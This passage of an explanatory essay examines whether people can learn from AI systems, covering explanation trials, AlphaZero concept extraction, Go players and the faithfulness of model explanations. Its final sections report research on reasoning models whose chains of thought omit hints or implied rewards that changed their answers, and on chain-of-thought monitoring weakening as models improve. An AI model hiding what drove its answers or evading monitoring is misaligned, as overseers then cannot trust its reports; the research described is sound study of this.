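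The analysis covered 144 people. Forty learned on their own from the training problems, 62 also read the models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by an expert. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits (*p* = 0.32), water pipes (*p* = 0.85) or lists (*p* = 0.41), so neither the models' explanations nor the expert's met the ultra-strong standard.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. With 40 people in one group and 62 in the other, it had a good chance of detecting only differences larger than about 0.57 standard deviations, and the effect of good teaching is often smaller than that.

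The researchers then looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first question. Among them, readers of the expert's text beat the self-taught group on circuits by 1.08 standard deviations, and beat readers of the models' text by 0.97. Readers of the models' text again did no better than the self-taught group. The team rightly called this analysis exploratory. A single question is a poor measure of ability, and large effects in small subgroups often shrink when someone repeats the study.

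The team attributes the difference to length and complexity. In 38 words, the expert explained how to choose a test by working out the two groups that each test would produce and picking the test whose smaller group is largest. The models' version takes more than 300 words to introduce a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder", and to give five steps for using them. These names come from the structure of the computer program and are of no use to a person trying to find a fault.

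Another of the models' explanations also seems to contain a mistake that the reviewers missed. It classes the gates that do not depend on the test point for power as possibly faulty "regardless" of the test's outcome. These include the gates before the test point, but according to the participants' instructions, all of those gates work if the lamp stays off. Errors in the text, as well as its length, may therefore have led some readers to do badly.

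The judging models' scores reflected none of this. The models rated the new explanations above the handwritten templates that had worked in the earlier experiments, and rated the templates as having too little context. The scores measured qualities such as depth and detail, which can make an explanation harder to learn from.

### What has changed with newer models

The circuit trial used language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that are now well behind the best. Nobody appears to have repeated it with the strongest models of late 2026, so it is weak evidence of what those models could teach. Some related work is more encouraging.

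Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, studied how people respond to children's arithmetic mistakes. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o real tutoring conversations that included replies from expert teachers, and asked it to write out the steps the experts seemed to follow. People with no experience of teaching maths then wrote their own replies to pupils. One group first read the model's steps, another read steps that experts had described in interviews, and a third received no guidance. Each group had between 85 and 99 people. The model's guidance brought novices closer to the experts than the experts' own guidance did.

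A likely reason is that experts do many things they can't put into words, while a model can infer some of them from what the experts do. GPT-4o had this advantage even though it was already an old model by then. But the outcome was a rating of how useful, caring and human each reply sounded, so the study does not show that any pupil would learn more. The novices also wrote their replies in the same session as they read the guidance. And the knowledge originally came from people, so Cho and colleagues showed that a model can pass on human skill, which is easier than teaching something only the machine has found.

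Another approach is to train a model on how people respond to its explanations. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for telling human writing from AI writing. People judged 63.8 per cent of texts correctly with the resulting explanations, but did little better than chance with the original ones. Because the explanations were about the texts people were judging at the time, the gain shows that explanations can help people make decisions, but not whether those people could do any better later, without explanations.

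The same work gives a reason to be careful about using a language model in place of a human learner. A model acting as a participant scored 76.4 per cent with the original explanations, far above real people. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) are more hopeful in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, and argue that a model's scores can be wrong while still ranking explanations correctly. The model ranks two explanations correctly if its errors on them differ by less than their human scores do.

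In teaching, the gap between two kinds of explanation is often small. In one of the human experiments that Kenny and colleagues used, people were taught to predict blood alcohol levels. Their average accuracy was 63.6 per cent after explanations of what would have changed the result, 61.4 per cent after causal explanations and 59.0 per cent with neither. If a simulated learner's error affected one kind of explanation 3 points more than the other, it could reverse the top two. Simulated learners can help researchers discard bad explanations early, but researchers still need to run the final test with people.

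### Setting up an unaided test

The evaluator should first decide who the learners are and what they should be able to do afterwards, then randomly assign them to three groups. The first group studies only the data, for as long as the other groups study and with the same feedback on practice problems. The second also gets the machine's explanation. The third gets the best explanation a human expert can write.

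The expert group shows whether the test can detect good teaching. If people who read the expert's explanation do no better than people who studied only the data, as happened in the main analysis of the circuit trial, a poor result for the machine is hard to interpret, because the problems may be too hard or too easy, or there may be too few participants. When only the machine has the answer, no expert explanation exists at first. Experts can sometimes write one after studying the machine's output, as the researchers in the retina study did. Otherwise, the evaluator has only the other two groups to compare.

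Researchers can also add a group with a dummy tutor, in case people improve merely because something is tutoring them. *Discovering the curriculum with AI* (2024) did this when teaching people an AI-discovered strategy for choosing between projects. People with the real tutor scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than those with a dummy tutor or none. When suitable learners are very rare, as in a study that taught chess grandmasters ideas taken from a chess program, researchers may have to compare each person's results before and after the teaching.

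A short test at the start shows whether the groups are equally able and makes the final comparison more precise. The test should not give away what is being taught. In the fruit-sorting experiment, a sorting test would have given some people practice too early, so Ai and colleagues used abstract pattern puzzles.

The final test should contain problems that nobody has seen during training. Some should be of the same kind as the training problems, some should apply the same idea in a different setting, and some should change a condition so that the usual answer no longer works. The evaluator should decide in advance whether the explanation may mention the other setting. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) found that people understood a second AI system best when the explanation showed how it related to the first, for example how the same risk factors affect heart disease and diabetes.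 These explanations took more mental effort to follow. Explaining the connection is good teaching, but the second setting then no longer tests whether learners can make it themselves.

Learners should also explain some of their answers. In the calculus experiment *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026), students who wrote explanations and got feedback from a language model completed about 17 practice problems, compared with 59 for students who only practised. Afterwards, both groups scored about 85 per cent on familiar problems. But the students who had practised explaining wrote better explanations on new kinds of problem, a difference that scoring answers alone would not have shown.

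Researchers should report results for each part of the skill, because an average can hide a failure. The strategy in *Discovering the curriculum with AI* required people to keep re-evaluating the project they were considering. People who had the tutor did this in only 11 per cent of test trials, compared with 7 per cent for people without it, even though the tutored group's overall scores had improved. In the Island Game, an average over all three kinds of position would have combined a benefit with a harm.

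The test should also come after a delay. Muggleton's and Ai's experiments tested people in the same session, which shows that they could follow an explanation but not that they would remember it. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) is a better model. Its participants came back after about two months and did new tasks without a refresher or guidance, though each group had only ten people. A sensible delay is roughly the time before learners will need the knowledge in real life. Classroom trials can use the timetable to set the delay, as *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) did by looking at how pupils managed the next unit.

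During the test, learners must have no access to the machine, its explanation or any other AI. This is hard to enforce online, so a supervised room is safer. The circuit trial included hidden instructions that would appear only if a participant copied the page into a language model, and the researchers removed people who failed such checks too often.

For knowledge that is meant to last, evaluators could also test whether learners can teach it to others. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) set up groups in which five "generations" of participants learned from one another, with machines only in the first, so any machine strategy still in use at the end must have passed from person to person.

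### How many people the test needs

In an invented example, the group that studied only the data averages 52 per cent on a delayed test, the group with the machine's explanation averages 61 per cent, and the group with the expert's explanation averages 74 per cent. The machine's explanation adds 9 points and the expert's adds 22, so the machine's explanation provides 9/22, or about 41 per cent, of the benefit of the expert's.

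Whether the 9 points are credible depends on the number of people and on how widely individual scores vary. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the scores and *δ* the difference to be detected. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *σ*² / *δ*² ≈ 15.7 *σ*² / *δ*²

people. Past experiments suggest realistic values for *σ*. The final scores in *Practice Less, Explain More* had standard deviations of about 14 to 20 percentage points. On the seven-question chemistry test of Muggleton and colleagues, they were about 27 to 34 points. For a difference of 9 points, this gives:

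| Standard deviation of scores | People per group, 80% chance of detection | People per group, 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 78 | 104 |
| 25 points | 122 | 163 |
| 30 points | 175 | 234 |

About 175 people per group is a reasonable target for a short test on an unfamiliar subject. If a quarter of them are likely to miss the delayed test, the evaluator would need to start with about 235 per group, or roughly 700 in all. If scores on an initial test have a correlation of 0.6 with the final scores, adjusting for them cuts the requirement from 175 to about 112. Smaller gains require much larger groups. Detecting the 4.6-point gain in the blood alcohol experiment would take almost four times as many people as detecting a 9-point gain.

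The 41 per cent is less certain than the 9 points because it depends on the results of all three groups. With 175 people in each group and a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 15 points for the machine's gain, and from about 14 to 66 per cent for its share of the expert's benefit. An evaluator could conclude from these results that the machine had taught people something and that the expert had taught them more, but not whether the machine was a quarter or half as effective as the expert.

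## Finding what a machine knows that people do not

People have to find a machine's discovery before they can teach it, and in a neural network it may be spread across thousands of unlabelled numbers. The most complete attempt to find such discoveries so far comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game, and became much stronger than any person. It combines a neural network, which takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win, with a search procedure that uses the network to explore sequences of moves and replies. Researchers first looked inside the network for ideas that chess players already have, and later for ideas new to them.

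### Familiar ideas inside AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, wrote familiar chess concepts as functions that give each position a number. For example, one function gives 1 if a player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of the others came from Stockfish, a chess program whose evaluation rules people had written by hand. For each concept, the team trained a linear probe, a formula that tries to predict the concept's value from the network's internal activity:

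*g*(*z*) = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *z*'s are the numbers in one layer of the network, and training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A weighted sum is too simple to work out a chess concept by itself. If the probe does well on new positions, and much better than a probe trained on the raw board, the network must have done most of the computation.

The probes recovered many human concepts, at least in part. Most became detectable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. AlphaZero's evaluations first depended on material, meaning the number and worth of each side's pieces, and later came to depend on subtler things such as the king's safety. The relative values it gave the pieces ended up close to those in beginners' books. This is encouraging for teaching, which can start from the concepts that the machine and the learner share.

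The probes also left much unexplained. Their accuracy usually stopped rising about halfway through the network, so the later layers were doing something the list of human concepts didn't cover. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its activity also matched Stockfish's measure of threats less closely.

However, differences from human play do not always reflect superior knowledge. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared how the resulting networks responded to a famous chess opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two strongly preferred a different reply. Human experts consider the two replies equally good. Anyone who had studied only one of these networks might have wrongly concluded that its preferred reply was better.

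### From two lines of play to a concept vector

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. The researchers assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, like the bolding vector in the font network. Nobody had identified these concepts, so the researchers had no examples to average. Instead, they compared good plans with worse ones.

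They began with two versions of AlphaZero, one rated 75 Elo points above the other and so expected to score about 61 per cent in games between them. The team kept positions where the two versions preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in its training. In each position, they paired the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rated lower or explored less. They ignored pairs in which both lines had similar ratings, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.

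AlphaZero might prefer a line because it increases something, such as the activity of the pieces. If so, the concept should be at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of the worse one. The team therefore looked for the vector *v* that solves this problem:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*, *j*) for all *t* ≤ *T* and *j* ≤ *T*′

- *v* is the concept vector, with one entry for each number in the chosen layer.
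- *z*⁺(*t*) is the layer's activity at step *t* of the preferred line.
- *z*⁻(*t*, *j*) is its activity at step *t* of a worse line that branches off at step *j*.
- The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, which gives the strength of the concept in that position.
- *T* is the length of the line, and *T*′ is the last branching point, set five steps earlier so that the worse lines run deep enough.
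- ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries, ignoring minus signs. Making it small pushes most entries to zero, so the vector keeps only what it needs.

AlphaZero might also prefer a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, in which case the inequality is reversed. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, and a computer can find it reliably.

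Suppose, as an invented example, that a layer contains only three numbers. Subtracting their values in the worse line from those in the preferred line gives 2, −1 and 3 in one comparison, and 2, 1 and −3 in another. Only the first number is higher in the preferred line both times. If *v* must score the preferred line at least 1 higher in each comparison, the smallest solution is (0.5, 0, 0), which picks out that number. Without a minimum gap, a vector of zeros would satisfy every inequality. The example also shows why the team compared each preferred line with several worse ones. With the first comparison alone, the smallest solution would have been (0, 0, ⅓), which relies on a difference that the second comparison reverses.

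To decide which layers to search, the team fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions the network's activity covered. AlphaZero's games covered about 5 per cent more directions than human games in layer 19 (8,269 against 7,857) and about 3 per cent more in layer 23 (6,771 against 6,544). They had no such advantage in the raw descriptions of the boards, with 728 directions against 730. The differences suggest that AlphaZero's games contain some patterns that human games don't, and the team searched these two layers.

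### Keeping what is teachable and new

Many of the resulting vectors described familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn them. For each vector, they collected more positions, called prototypes, in which the vector separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, choosing the latest one that agreed with the final version's top move in fewer than a fifth of the prototypes. The student could therefore play chess but apparently had not learned the concept.

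The team trained the student on some of the prototypes to reduce

loss = Σ KL(*π*ₜ(*x*), *π*ₛ(*x*))

where *π*ₜ(*x*) and *π*ₛ(*x*) are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to each move in position *x*, KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and the sum runs over the training prototypes. They then counted how often the two networks chose the same move in prototypes the student had not seen. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

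For the remaining concepts, students trained for 50 passes on a small set of prototypes reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But the students trained on prototypes also got better at random positions, so they probably learned some general chess skill along with the concept.

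A useful concept may still be one that people already have. To check this, the team extracted two sets of basic directions from the network's activity, *h*₁, *h*₂, … from human games and *a*₁, *a*₂, … from AlphaZero's games. They then measured how well *k* directions from each set could reconstruct the concept vector:

novelty = min ‖*v* − Σ *βᵢhᵢ*‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ *γᵢaᵢ*‖²

The first term is the smallest error that any choice of weights *β* can achieve using directions from human games. The second is the same for AlphaZero's games, with weights *γ*. A positive score means the directions from AlphaZero's games fit the concept better. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of *k* they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

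The novelty score measures what appears in human games, but a grandmaster might understand an idea that is rarely played. A high score could also come from a familiar idea in an unfamiliar setting, and Schut and colleagues accept that new chess concepts will often resemble old ones, such as giving up a piece for a long-term advantage. The score is good at ruling out ordinary ideas, but only strong players can judge whether the remaining ones are new to them.

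### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each went through three phases covering three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, the players looked for the best continuation in each position. In the second, they studied the same positions alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The team randomly assigned puzzles to the first or third phase. No one told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

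| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

The published table lists 7 out of 15 for the fourth player, but the 6-point gain it gives would fit 7 out of 16 better. Together, the players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

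The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, fell for two and stayed the same for three, so the standard error should be at least 0.32. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, but by a smaller margin.

The bigger weakness is the lack of a control group. The players may have improved because AlphaZero's lines prompted them to look for strange moves, not because they had learned particular concepts. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely for world champions, who look for unobvious moves all the time. That is plausible, but a fairly easy change to the design would have tested it. The players studied different concepts, so each could also have tried some puzzles based on concepts that only another player had studied. If they had improved just as much on those,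 learning particular concepts would have explained little of the improvement. The study also falls short of Michie's ultra-strong standard, because nobody studied the positions for the same length of time without AlphaZero's lines.

The players' comments are better evidence that the ideas were unfamiliar. They described positions as "very complicated" and ideas as "clever" and "something new". In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square from which Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it. The detour leaves Black's king exposed by drawing the pawn forward, although it looks like a wasted move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and still have the better position. The sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

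That explains one position well, including what would change if a part were different, but it doesn't explain the concept. In a second puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to push a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, so there was apparently something to learn, but nobody could put it into words. The study is reasonable evidence that people can pick up a machine's ideas from examples, but much weaker evidence that they understood them.

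### What Go players learned by themselves

Professional Go players provide a much larger test. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and programs stronger than any person became widely available the following year. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to find the best move in each position and to estimate each side's chances of winning. They scored each human move as

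decision quality = 100 − (*W*ₐ − *W*ₕ)

where *W*ₐ is the percentage chance of winning after KataGo's move and *W*ₕ is the chance after the human's. If KataGo's move gives a 55 per cent chance and the player's move gives 52 per cent, the player scores 97.

Decision quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence no earlier game in the database contained. After 2016 this move started to come earlier, even though a growing database should make it come later. Before 2016, new moves scored about 0.61 points below other moves by the same players. Afterwards, new moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which almost closed the gap.

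Perhaps the players had just memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues ran several checks:

- About 60 per cent of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these had improved too.
- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence not seen before, yet moves 21 to 50 also got better.
- Players improved at replying when an opponent departed from the program's best line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.
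- Adding 600,000 computer-generated moves to the database, dated just before 2016, hardly changed the rise in new moves.

Together these make it very unlikely that memorising moves explains the whole improvement. But they don't show that the players understood the moves, because people can imitate a pattern as well as a particular move. A player might notice that programs often use a certain formation and use it successfully in new positions without knowing why it works. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* points to a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as such a program, and suggests that people are copying machine solutions. Both accounts are probably partly right. To find out how far each is right, someone would have to ask the players to explain their moves.

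The timing alone does not prove that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes better evidence from a separate study of Korean players. Players with access to the programs improved significantly, while those serving in the army, who had no access, did not. The review also reports that younger professionals gained considerably more than older ones.

The Go players did all this without anyone extracting a concept vector. They had years to study and could test their own ideas against the program, which the four grandmasters could not do with AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues suggest adding this kind of interaction to future studies. For experts with plenty of time and a program to practise against, it may even be a better use of effort than searching inside the network. Extracting concepts is more useful when experiments are slow or expensive, as they often are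 in science, or when nobody knows what to try.

### Concepts without names

Chess players can discuss a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, because they have a word for it. AlphaZero's concepts have no names, and existing chess terms fit them only roughly. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that this problem will arise wherever machines and people categorize the world differently, and that people should coin new words for machine concepts. A good new word would be general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. It would also discourage people from assuming that a machine's concept matches the nearest human one. For example, if a signal in a network roughly tracks whether a film review is positive, calling it "sentiment" hides the cases where the signal and the review's sentiment differ.

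Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can always describe a new idea with the words they already have, but argue that new words are useful because long descriptions are awkward to reuse and combine. People can build "houseboat" and "courthouse" from "house", which would be hard if they had to describe a house each time. This argument is convincing for concepts that people use often, but a name isn't much help to someone who doesn't yet have the concept, as Hewitt and colleagues also recognise. A name for AlphaZero's bishop-and-queen idea would let the grandmasters discuss it, but they would still have to learn the idea from the positions.

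Hewitt and colleagues also showed how to add a word to a language model. The model converts each word it reads into a list of numbers, and the researchers give it an invented word and train only that word's list. In one experiment, a model called Gemma wrote several answers to each question and then scored them. The researchers trained a new word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so that it came to mean roughly "good, according to Gemma". When the researchers asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, the answers averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for answers that were extremely not good. The first group tended to be effusive, and the second included refusals. A user can learn about Gemma's preferences this way, but not about which answers are actually good.

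A model can also try to define the new word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven properties of an answer, such as flattery, brevity and being wrong, and asked Gemma what each word meant. They checked a definition by substituting it for the word in a request and measuring whether Gemma behaved the same way. On average, the new words moved Gemma 92 per cent of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples, and its longer definitions moved it 83 per cent of the way. But for a word that made Gemma overuse "like", the definition moved it only 32 per cent of the way.

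Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word meaning "in a single sentence". People don't ordinarily use "lack" to mean "brief", but when the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. For Gemini, a different model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym. It does very well on their check, but people would learn almost nothing from it, so a definition that works on a machine still needs testing on people. Similarly, every AlphaZero concept that reached the grandmasters had passed a teaching test with a network as the student, but the players improved on only eight of the 13.

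Ayonrinde (2025), in *Position*, gives a more general reason to pay attention to the learner. A good explanation has to be faithful to the model, understandable to the person and well communicated, and Ayonrinde thinks that interpretability research has concentrated on faithfulness. One proposed remedy, Pre-Explanation Learning, uses the machine's internal activity to teach people the concepts they need before giving them the explanation. This resembles the fruit-sorting experiment, where people who first learned to merge two sorted rows were better at sorting. With AlphaZero, a learner might study prototypes of one concept until they can recognise new examples, and only then discuss why a particular move works.

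People may remain unable to learn some of a machine's concepts. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) asked why some directions in a network's activity make sense to people and others don't. The grandmasters' results show that people, or at least the best players in the world, can learn a few directions that have no human label. They don't show how to predict which ones, so for now researchers have to find out by trying to teach them.

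### Using a model as a microscope

The AlphaZero study is an example of what some researchers call microscope AI. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's summary of discussions with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, describes the idea. People would train a model on data about some part of the world, such as the weather or the human body. They would then study its internal activity to learn what it had found, and use that knowledge to make better decisions themselves instead of letting the model decide. The idea draws heavily on Carter and Nielsen's hope that computers could give people new concepts as well as answers.

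Its supporters also see a safety advantage. A model that writes explanations might learn to write whatever readers find persuasive. Researchers who look for patterns in the model's internal activity could still misread them, but they have less reason to expect deliberate deception, because those patterns were not produced for a reader.

Microscope AI works only if the model contains something people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract. Some machines perform well without containing any explanations. Thompson's endgame table played perfectly, but it contained millions of separate moves and no strategy. Neural networks are more promising because they have to handle cases that were not in their training data, which makes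 them more likely to learn general patterns. AlphaZero probably lies between these extremes. Its network contains concepts that other players can learn, but it also searches through many positions. When a move works only because of a particular sequence many moves later, a concept may help a player see where to look without fully explaining why the move works.

Outside games, there are fewer cases of people learning something new from a machine. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare example of machine discoveries changing how people solve problems. The retina research is one of the closer cases in science, although the network's results suggested where to look and people worked out the differences. Tools for extracting concepts are improving. In March 2026, MIT News described a method that takes the concepts a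 vision model has learned for a task and puts them into words. The researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. But they aimed to explain the model's predictions, not to discover something new about the things in the images.

Finding new concepts is harder in science than in chess. Chess has databases of games going back centuries, which Schut and colleagues could use as a rough record of what people know. A biologist who finds an unfamiliar concept in a model would have to search the literature and ask specialists whether it is new. Researchers can also use a chess program to check whether a move is good, but they cannot use a model of the human body to settle whether the patterns it has learned are real. In the retina study, four of the nine hypotheses failed on new images. Researchers who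 look inside a model should therefore treat what they find as a hypothesis and budget for experiments to test it.

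## Checking that an explanation matches how the machine reached its result

How a machine reached its result matters most to people who can't check the result independently, as is often the case with a diagnosis or a recommendation.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, the case of a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache, nausea and mildly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, because the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Suppose the patient's doctor then learns that the laboratory mixed up the blood samples. Whether the doctor should discount the suggestion depends on how much the model relied on the liver result. According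 to the researchers' analysis of the model's internal activity, it relied mostly on the pregnancy, then on the blood pressure, and only weakly on the liver result, so the doctor could reasonably still ask about the patient's vision.

The doctor needs a faithful explanation, one that matches the process that produced the output. An explanation can be sensible, and even correct about the subject, without being faithful.

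### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked the same model for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the model had used a different one. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92. Another worked out the last digit exactly, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two pathways together give the right answer without carrying.

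The researchers couldn't read this off the model's individual neurons, since most neurons do several unrelated jobs. They trained a replacement model that approximately reproduces the original's activity using 30 million "features", few of which are active at once. Many features respond to a single recognisable idea. The team then worked in three steps:

1. They labelled the features. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. On such a plot, a feature for "6 plus 9" shows up as regularly spaced dots, and a feature for "the sum is near 92" as a diagonal band.
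2. They traced how the features affected one another and the output, and drew the result as an attribution graph. The graph for the conversation in which the model explained itself contained the same addition features as the graph for the bare sum, so the model had not switched to the school method when it was chatting.
3. They changed features in the original model and observed what it did. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose year of publication is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model wrote 1998.

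The third step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about the original.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to add by whatever method gave correct sums, and it learned to explain addition separately, by imitating explanations in its training data. Its account of carrying the one is a good teaching explanation, because a child could use it to add other numbers, but it misdescribes how the model reached its own answer.

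The evidence for the stated reason was stronger in the preeclampsia case. When the researchers suppressed the features for preeclampsia, the model's most likely suggestion changed to asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of the bile disorders it had also represented as possible diagnoses. In a third case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain and wrote that this could point to a more acute and life-threatening condition, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether that consideration had influenced the suggestion.

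Attribution graphs gave the team satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. The method also leaves out what determines which earlier words the model draws on, which is sometimes the crucial step. It often can't confirm a true explanation, though it can expose a false one, as it did with the addition.

### Planting a hint

Most users can't look inside a model, but they can change what goes into it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out a common test of this kind. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer, then picks one of the other options at random and asks again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks that option is right. If the model switches to the professor's option, the hint has probably changed its answer, and the researcher checks whether the chain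 of thought mentions it. The usual score is

mention rate = switches where the chain of thought mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted option

Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 50 of 200 questions and mentions the hint in 20 of those cases, a mention rate of 40 per cent. But models sometimes change their answers for no obvious reason. If this one changes 12 per cent of its answers when the researcher repeats the question without the hint, that makes 24 changes. Spread evenly over the three other options, about 8 would land on the hinted one by chance. Only about 42 switches would then be due to the hint, and the mention rate would be 20/42, or about 48 per cent.

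Chen, Benton and colleagues report tests like this on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed a model's answer, the chain of thought usually didn't mention the hint. Reasoning models may still be an improvement on earlier models. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without this training, but the study used only one kind of hint and one set of questions.

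A model's answer can be influenced by something the model never mentions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code to its instructions that implied a reward for even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They tested this on a single prompt and found that small changes to it could alter the behaviour. The replies were also just numbers, so the test doesn't show how often a long chain of thought would leave out such an influence.

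*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to how people interpret these tests. A chain of thought can leave out the hint and still accurately describe other parts of the reasoning, and it can mention a hint that the model may not have used. This is a fair objection to calling every chain that omits the hint false. It is less reassuring to someone who has to rely on the model's reasons, because the test counts only cases where the answer changed to the hinted option. If a doctor includes a guess in the question and that guess determines which diagnosis comes back, an accurate list of the other considerations would still mislead the doctor about how much independent support the guess has.

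Researchers can also edit the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* describes earlier work on Claude models that cut the chain short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, it probably didn't need that half. If an inserted mistake should have changed the answer but didn't, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording matters beyond its meaning. The results vary with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a score from one set of questions is weak evidence about a different use.

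### When the writing does the work

The model that added 36 and 59 explained its answer only after giving it, so the explanation could not have helped it reach the answer. A reasoning model writes its chain of thought before answering, which is a good reason to expect some chains of thought to be informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the text can then be part of the computation, storing intermediate results that later steps use. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing, at least some of the necessary work has to go through the text.

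This argument gets weaker as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports OpenAI's research on two imperfect indicators of how easily people can monitor a model through its chain of thought: how well the model reasons without one, and how well it can control what it writes in one. Models that are better at predicting text reason better without a chain of thought, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control over what it writes there. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent.

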